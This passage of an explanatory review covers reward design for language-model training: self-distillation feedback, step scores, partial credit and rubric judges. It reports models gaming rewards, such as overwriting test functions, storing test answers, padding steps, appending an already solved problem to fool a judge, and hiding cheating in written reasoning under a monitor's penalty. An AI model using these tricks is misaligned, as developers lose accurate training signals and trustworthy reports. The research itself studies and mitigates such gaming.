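In comparisons on other tasks, the content of feedback matters more. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests 16 kinds of information for the self-teacher on three sets of agent tasks with three models. Observations from the environment, strategies that address the model's mistakes, and detailed examples often helped, while a correct solution alone was not enough. Some leaked information changed how well the self-teacher did without helping the policy. Robert and Qader also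 report an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a strong model taught a weaker one. On the C-Eval test, the weaker model scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had hints for each step.

### Correct feedback that models fail to use

Feedback can teach a model only if the model, or its self-teacher, uses it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this without changing any weights. A model answered a question. If its answer was wrong, it got feedback and tried again, up to ten times. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback after reading the correct answer and, when available, the full solution. A program hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

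In a control condition, models were told only that their answer was wrong. They had as many tries as with detailed feedback, so any further benefit from detailed feedback had to come from its content. That benefit was large on hard questions. With detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than with the bare verdict, a difference of eight problems out of thirty. On the science test GPQA, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. However, the feedback could contain most of a solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a diagnosis alone would have helped as much.

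Even so, the best models scored 15 to 25 points lower on AIME, and 3 to 8 points lower on GPQA, than they could have by using all the feedback correctly. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the remaining errors of two versions of Claude 3.7. On the four tests they examined, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to a failure to apply clear and accurate feedback. In multiple-choice tests, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options. Forcing them to avoid earlier answers helped but didn't close the gap. The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps.

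These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better. But *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found a related problem in training. When the model had only one attempt at each task, raw feedback from the environment made self-distillation worse. The paper attributes this to the fact that such feedback often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. Its method therefore has the self-teacher work out the cause first, so the explanation is part of the method and the model doesn't have to infer it.

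### Credit for words that fit any task

Even when feedback concerns the right attempt, part of the signal it produces has little to do with the task. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, start from the advantage that SDPO gives each token. If the model's probabilities with and without feedback are consistent with each other, these advantages add up over an attempt to

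$$\sum_t A_t(y_t) = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, y)}{P(f \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ the attempt and $f$ the feedback. The sum measures how much more likely the feedback becomes once the attempt is known. An attempt can score well because its reasoning fits the task, or because it contains phrases that tend to go with that kind of feedback on any task.

In one of their examples, a programming problem about strings of zeros and ones, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" got about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. To find generic words like these, the researchers keep the attempt and the feedback but replace the task with another one from the same batch. A word is generic if the self-teacher still gives it a high probability.

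CREDIT subtracts a tenth of each token's log-probability under the replacement task from that token's advantage. If "import" has a probability of 0.8 under the replacement task and "swap" has 0.01, the advantage of "import" rises by $-0.1 \times \log 0.8 = 0.02$ and that of "swap" by $-0.1 \times \log 0.01 = 0.46$. Removing the generic part entirely from the string example left credit for relevant words such as "swap" and "contiguous", and penalised "median", which belonged to the wrong algorithm.

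CREDIT did better overall than SDPO on programming, science and tool use with both Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The improvement was clearest with OLMo, so it isn't limited to Qwen models. This suggests that task-specific credit helps more than generic credit. But SDPO also beat GRPO on the science questions without CREDIT's correction, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from generic credit.

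### Collapse and leakage

Self-distillation can also take abilities away through collapse, a narrowing of the model's range of solutions that can happen while its average accuracy rises. Robert and Qader cite measurements by Nicolicioiu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, where self-distillation raised the success rate of a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

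One cause is the choice of example. If a model solves a geometry problem with algebra nine times out of ten and with a symmetry argument once, a randomly chosen success will usually use algebra. A self-teacher given that example will tend to score the symmetry argument lower, although it is also correct. Losing correct methods matters for later training because GRPO provides no learning signal on a problem that the model no longer solves in any attempt.

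Collapse isn't inevitable. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, the share of competition problems solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 42% to 57% with the right solutions and to 66% with solutions to other problems. That model started with low accuracy, so it had more room to improve.

Leakage means the policy learns to rely on information it won't have later. Because a self-teacher already has the answer, it gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which models often write before checking their work or trying another approach. A policy that learns to leave these words out may write as confidently as the self-teacher without having the answer. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues measured relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length, enough to lower a score of 60% to about 50%.

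Zhang and colleagues found reasons to doubt that the loss of hesitation words is the whole explanation. Their self-teachers discouraged these words whether the policy answered directly or reasoned at length during training, but the policy improved in the first case and got worse in the second. Weakening the training signal on those words hardly changed how often the policy used them. Ichihara and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in longer training when the self-teacher read only solutions to other problems, so a leaked answer can't be the only cause of such losses.

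One remedy is to limit what the self-teacher passes on. Robert and Qader describe a method called AR-OPD, in which one version of the teacher gets the first half of the worked reasoning and another gets the full solution. The training target is 60% of the way from the first version's probabilities to the second's. This reduced the number of shortcuts by more than 20%.

### Distillation before rubric training

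A teacher model can also be given a rubric. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model as the teacher, so this is not self-distillation. The paper compared distillation from this teacher, reinforcement learning on the rubric score, and the two in sequence.

During training, distillation levelled off below direct rubric training on all three of their tests. The judge behind those scores was the same model that supplied the rewards, which may have favoured direct training. A different judge, which had to quote evidence before giving credit for content, produced these final scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 is the maximum:

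| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RubricHub Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward only | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| Distillation only | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| Imitating the teacher's answers, then rubric reward | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
| Distillation, then rubric reward | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

According to this judge, distillation alone was about as good as direct training on health questions, worse on research questions and better on science. Distillation followed by rubric training did best on all three. That combination had extra training and help from a teacher model with 32 billion weights, so its lead over direct training overstates the value of distillation. A fairer comparison is with imitating the same teacher's answers before rubric training. Starting with distillation instead scored 0.07 to 0.08 higher on health and research questions and 0.01 higher on science.

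Wang and colleagues also ran distillation with a teacher that hadn't read the rubric. The policy's best score was lower on all three tests, so the rubric's content contributed to the gain. This differs from the mathematics experiments, where the right solution often added little or nothing. The rubric adds information about what a good answer to a health question should cover, whereas a competition problem already determines what counts as a right answer.

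## Whether richer reward is easier to game: arguments, partial credit and step scores

Richer reward gives a model more to learn from, but it may also be easier to game. Critics expect each added score to create another loophole. Defenders reply that a single score creates the largest loophole, because a model can neglect whatever that score doesn't measure.

### More scores, more loopholes

Every score in a reward is a proxy for what the designer wants. A pass-or-fail reward for the program that averages school marks uses one proxy, the result of ten tests. If the designer adds scores for readable names, short code and sound reasoning, the reward has four proxies, and a model can raise any of them without writing a better program.

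Training also tends to raise the score that is easiest to improve first. In NVIDIA's mathematics experiment, a model learned to write short answers within about 100 updates, while its correctness initially fell.

The extra scores are also often the least reliable. A program can compare a final answer with a stored one, but deciding whether a reason is sound usually takes a judge. Training can exploit weaknesses in judges, whether they score steps, apply rubrics or write critiques.

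Adding criteria makes at least one loophole more likely, but it doesn't necessarily expose more of the reward. Suppose each criterion has a 5% chance of containing a loophole, independently of the others. With ten criteria, the chance of at least one loophole is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. But if the ten count equally, each loophole exposes only a tenth of the reward, so on average 5% of the reward is open to exploitation, the same as with a single criterion. If an attempt has to meet all ten criteria to score anything, exploiting one loophole isn't enough.

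However, real criteria are rarely independent. If the same judge applies all ten and tends to accept confident claims, a response may game every criterion by sounding confident, and the extra criteria add little protection.

### What an incomplete measure costs

A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supports the case for richer reward. The theorem applies when a person cares about several qualities of the world but an agent's reward covers only some of them. Because the qualities compete for limited resources, the agent can eventually raise the rewarded ones only by lowering the others.

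Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, no score can fall below 0, and the system starts with the invented values in the first row.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
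|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward and the total value rise together at first. The reward then keeps rising while the total value falls below its starting point, so designers who watched only the reward would not notice the decline.

Rewarding more qualities raises the final total here. Maximising revenue alone would give 10, rewarding three qualities would give 17.3, and rewarding all four would give 20.

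The theorem's conclusion is more severe than the example's. For any level of satisfaction, however low, an agent that pushes an incomplete reward as far as it can will eventually leave the person below that level if certain conditions hold. The reward must be continuous and keep rising with each quality it covers. Past some point, changing the world further in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. At least one omitted quality must also be able to fall far enough, a condition the example doesn't meet because its scores stop at 0.

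The theorem applies to a reward that covers nine qualities out of ten just as it applies to a reward that covers one, so it doesn't show that a longer list of criteria is safe. It doesn't apply to a pass-or-fail reward, because that reward stops rising once an attempt passes. Under such a reward, a model gains nothing by making its code less readable to pass by a wider margin, but it also gains nothing by keeping the code readable.

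Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave the qualities that the reward omits as they were, which is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of them. The penalty for drifting too far from the original model, common in language model training, is a crude version of this remedy. The second is for people to keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This helps only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up and doesn't waste resources.

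### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to maximise however training happens to proceed. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

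where $J$ is the average total reward. In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress but makes things worse.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. It gives nothing for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

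That safety no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. The proxy scores the first policy higher, at 1 versus 0.9, even though its true value is lower, at 1 versus 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general in settings with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action. If the possible policies include all those that give every action some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. But for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without treating them all as equal.

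Language models give every token some probability, so they are closer to the first case, although no single network can represent every such policy. By this standard, a set of tests, a rubric and a list of step scores are all hackable unless they rank policies exactly as the designers would. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer simple rewards to rich ones.

It also doesn't predict that the hack will occur in training, and experiments are needed to find out which hacks do. One badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training never gets near either of them. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue this. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should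 specify how low the true reward has to fall.

### Partial credit

A graded reward can reinforce a hack that would earn nothing under a binary reward. For example, a program that stores the answers to some of its ten tests instead of calculating them can get partial credit for those tests even if it fails the rest.

| Program | Share of tests passed | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stores 6 answers | 0.6 | 0 |
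| Stores all 10 answers | 1 | 1 |
| Calculates averages but crashes on an empty class | 0.7 | 0 |

Partial credit adds 0.1 for each stored answer, so training can lead a model to the full hack one answer at a time. With all-or-nothing credit, the model gets no reward until it stores all ten answers in one attempt. If it stored each answer half the time, independently of the others, that would happen on average once in 1,024 attempts. Partial credit has this effect whether or not the designers want the output it leads to. In the film quote experiment by Clay and colleagues, the effect was useful because it led models towards an output they almost never produced.

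Once a model has found the full hack, partial credit can reduce the hack's advantage over honest attempts. For example, in a group of four attempts, one might store the answers to all ten tests while three honest programs pass nine, five and two.

| Attempt | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with all-or-nothing credit |
|---|---|---|
| Stores all 10 answers | +0.35 | +0.75 |
| Honest, passes 9 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
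| Honest, passes 5 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Honest, passes 2 | −0.45 | −0.25 |

With partial credit, the hack still comes out ahead, but by less, and training reinforces the best honest program instead of penalizing it. The hack's advantage is still smaller after dividing by the standard deviation, at 0.95 with partial credit and 1.5 without it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two rewards on programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. With partial credit, cheating took hold slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the final rate of cheating was almost the same. The first 50 hacks in each run did get a lower average advantage with partial credit, as in the table, because the other attempts scored higher.

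This is evidence against the common belief that partial credit prevents hacking. It is weaker evidence about whether partial credit causes hacking, because overwriting the test function passes every test at once. The experiment doesn't cover hacks that a model could discover piece by piece, where partial credit looks most dangerous.

### Step scores that models learn to inflate

Process rewards can also be gamed through length, because a model chooses how many steps to write. In the version of GRPO with step scores described at the start, each step's advantage depends on the sum of the scores from that step on. If most steps get positive scores, a solution can get more reward just by having more steps.

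Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores made training collapse almost immediately. They illustrate the cause with a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The solution has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of which are wrong. The table shows how strongly two ways of assigning credit would encourage or discourage each step, before a baseline is subtracted.

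| Step | Sum of scores | Based on the worst step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum strongly encourages planning and discourages calculating. The whole attempt scores 2.54 but would have scored 2.71 had it stopped after the third step. Models trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem.

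The remedy that Cheng and colleagues propose is to judge a solution by its worst step. They replace each step's score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i,$$

and then add up the new scores as before. The fraction is largest for the lowest score. As the setting $T$ approaches 0, only the worst step keeps its score and the others drop to 0. Extra planning can't raise the score of the worst step, so padding no longer pays. In the example, every step now gets a negative value, and the first error gets the largest penalty.

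With this change, models trained only on step scores did about as well as models trained on checked answers, with 30% as many updates. The best model trained from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B used step scores supplemented with 10% verifiable rewards, which check the final answer, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests.

The models still cheated, some by writing the whole answer as one step and others by writing no steps at all. A binary reward is also unsafe if its checker is unreliable. The answer checker here accepted some long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training on them caused a collapse within five updates.

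Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw models exploit the number of steps in both directions. One of their rewards was

$$0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the judge, and $y$ is 1 if the judge accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one. Its steps earn $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.30$. If the model splits the three correct steps into fifteen trivial ones, they earn $0.4 \times 15/16 = 0.375$, although the mathematics is the same. Models did learn to break simple operations into needless steps. Under another reward, which divided each step's score by the number of steps, they put everything into a single step.

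In a third trick, which did not involve step scores, models ended their answer with an unrelated problem they had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the tests fell to almost zero. The researchers stopped this by allowing only one final answer and no text after it.

With these restrictions in place, training on the judge's verdicts raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training that rewarded matching the correct answer. The judge wrote out a check of every step before giving a verdict on the whole solution, but training used only the verdict. The judge had learned from verdicts that another model produced without seeing the correct answers. Coin-flip rewards produced no improvement, so the gain wasn't just an effect of training a Qwen model on any signal.

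On three of the tests, the researchers also compared ways of using the judge's opinion of each step.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked final answer | 38.0% |
| Judge's verdict only | 41.1% |
| Verdict, but only for steps that the judge's opinion matches | 44.0% |

The method in the last row encourages correct steps in accepted solutions, discourages wrong steps in rejected ones, and leaves other steps alone. Without added penalties, models padded their solutions under this method too. The tests include two AIME competitions with thirty questions each, so one more right answer on either would raise the average by about a point. The results suggest that step scores can be a useful addition to a verdict, but small changes in how they enter the reward determine whether they help or lead to padding.

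### When the step score rises and the results fall

The clearest example of step scores and results moving apart comes from video editing. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to make parts of film trailers. It had to select shots, put them in order, trim them, and add sound and transitions. A judge scored each turn of the model's work during training, and the advantage of a turn was

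$$A = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A^{\text{process}},$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the step scores. One run used only the outcome, and another kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. A separate run started at 0.5, lowered the weight between updates 20 and 30, and used only the outcome after that. The table shows the results on films that weren't in the training set.

| Training | Overall score | Sound and transitions | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
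|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

The judge's step scores encouraged sensible habits, such as looking at more frames and reconsidering mistakes. When these scores had a fixed weight, the model overdid those habits. After about update 30, its step scores kept rising while its outcome scores fell. It went on inspecting material until it used up its budget, often without delivering an edit. The judge may have scored each extra inspection well because it assessed one turn at a time.

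Reducing the weight to zero kept most of the early benefit. Nearly all of the gain over outcome-only training came from the sound and transitions task, which was the longest, at about 87 turns for the untrained model. It also mixed good and bad turns more than the other tasks did, so a single outcome score was a weaker measure of any one turn. On selecting and trimming shots, outcome-only training was slightly better.

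The researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so another task might need a different schedule. Still, the experiment supports a limited use of step scores. They can help a model start learning, and training can then rely mainly on the outcome before the model learns to exploit the scores.

### Why developers fall back on pass or fail

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described a case in which a judge failed. A model in training suddenly began to get perfect scores in mathematics. Its solutions started normally and then turned into nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh", but the judge rated them as certainly correct. The judge's training data had not included such text, so it had not learned to reject it.

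Developers can add that string to the judge's training data and label it as wrong, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other weak points. He estimates that training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. The video editing run, which went wrong after about 30 updates, fits that estimate.

The judge in this story returned one score for the whole solution, so the danger comes from the judge, not from the amount of detail in the reward. Process rewards face this danger more often because, as Karpathy notes, automatically giving credit for a partial solution is not as simple as matching a final answer.

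Penalties can go wrong in a similar way. Wong and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a judge to read a model's written reasoning and penalised signs of cheating during training. Under such a penalty, the model can keep cheating and learn to obscure it in its reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards for its reasoning models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power. The company adds that its failure doesn't prove process rewards can't work, and the later results with worst-step scoring suggest they can.

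For mathematics, programming and logic, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. R1-Zero's reward therefore already combined two scores, weighted equally. For R1, DeepSeek also rewarded reasoning that stayed in one language, which made the model slightly less accurate but easier to read, a trade-off the designers wanted. Extra scores did little harm when a simple rule could measure them.

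DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests, where no rule could identify a good answer. It trained on the preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Exposure was also short in the video editing run, where the judge was phased out early.

An all-or-nothing reward also removes the gain from padding. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, of which eight are true. If the reward is the share of true claims, the model can raise it from 0.8 to 0.9 by adding ten trivial true facts, without correcting either error. If one false claim makes the whole biography score 0, the extra facts gain nothing. But the model could then avoid errors by writing a single safe sentence, so the designers would still need to reward a useful amount of detail.

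Pass-or-fail reward is a limited safeguard against gaming. DeepSeek reports that comparing an answer with a known correct answer resists hacking when the answer is a phrase or a sentence. This works much less well for long or open-ended writing, where people may disagree about what counts as correct.

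## How models game rubrics, and what reduces it

Developers often train models with rubrics for medical advice and other open-ended tasks. A model can raise its rubric score without answering better if the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of a judging error. A heart patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

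*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an omission in a rubric. An answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A better judge would have noticed that the model never asked for the patient's location, but even a perfect judge would have given the Paris answer full marks, because the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

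In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI studied both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in another.

A reference panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers with the same rubrics and instructions. Its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

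Every 25 updates, the researchers looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Each is 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

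| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was for criteria that the panel unanimously considered unmet. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem, and their medical rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

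The rise in the rate of wrong credit is stronger evidence of gaming than its level, because an inconsistent judge will newly credit some criteria by chance even if the model learns nothing. But the rate can also rise because the model is running out of real improvements, which makes wrong credit a larger share of the total.

Training with the weak judge still improved the model overall. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 updates, then fell to 27.7% by update 450. With the strong judge, the score peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so developers who watched only those scores would have trained for too long.

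Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's input, let the policy write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of when the panel's score peaked.

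### Three kinds of judging error

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge erred in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below are invented and use the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Applies the right formula and shows the calculation | Applies the formula but gives only the result |
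| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the first dose is only partial | Recommends a partial dose without giving a reason |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Recommends giving bicarbonate cautiously |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

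Fan and Yoon tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could satisfy the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The required content affected the verdicts, but much less than it should have.

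One such error can reverse an update. Suppose four attempts score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the 0.6 includes 0.2 for a criterion that attempt doesn't meet. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +0.075. With the correct score of 0.4, its advantage would be −0.075.

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge scores three things for each criterion and counts only the lowest score: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Compared with GRPO and a fixed judge, their full method raised scores by 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research. The full method also revises the rubrics during training, so these gains don't show how much the stricter scoring contributed.

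### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Even with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found signs that the medical answers had got worse. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

The graders without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

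| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models made both comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the contents of the rubrics caused it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding something, down from 51.6%.

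The answers also became almost three times as long. They contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the rubric score.

The grading instructions probably made the reversal look larger. Graders without a rubric had to count false claims and rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter one with none, so a model with a constant error rate loses points just by writing more. The reversal was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

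In a comparison of all four runs, a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### Easy points can make up for a serious mistake

A rubric that includes everything that matters can still reward bad answers if it simply adds up the points, as the earlier sodium bicarbonate rubric did. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the critical item, telling the patient to call an ambulance, and 1 point for each of five easy items, such as a reminder to drink water. An answer that meets only the five easy items earns 5 of 10 points, the same as an answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance.

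Training may also favour the easy items because they are quicker to learn. Suppose the critical item carries half the reward and the easy items share the other half. If the model meets the critical item 30% of the time and each easy item 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.35. Learning to include every easy item would add 0.30 to that average, while doubling its success on the critical item would add only 0.15.

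*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) argues that this compensation between criteria causes much of the harm from rubric training. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and evaluated it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on detailed, question-specific criteria similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

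Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that wordiness should not distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers also tested the reward before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

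The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a mistake that cancels the group's credit. If the ambulance item shares a group with two easy items, an answer that misses it can earn at most 3 of 10 points instead of 5.

The table compares this remedy with other changes to the training.

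| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with triple weight for critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall grade after reading all the criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

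Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria recovered almost none. A single overall grade worked about as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' results.

ProRubric's model still did much worse on appropriateness than the untrained one, partly because points in one group can still make up for failure in another. In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails the group on recognising an emergency, which has a weight of 59, can still earn 75% of the points. In the editing test, deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric.

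*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important failures, but its results support both explanations. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 even with an ordinary sum. That gain is almost as large as the one from grouping. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1. However, the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so some gain is unsurprising.

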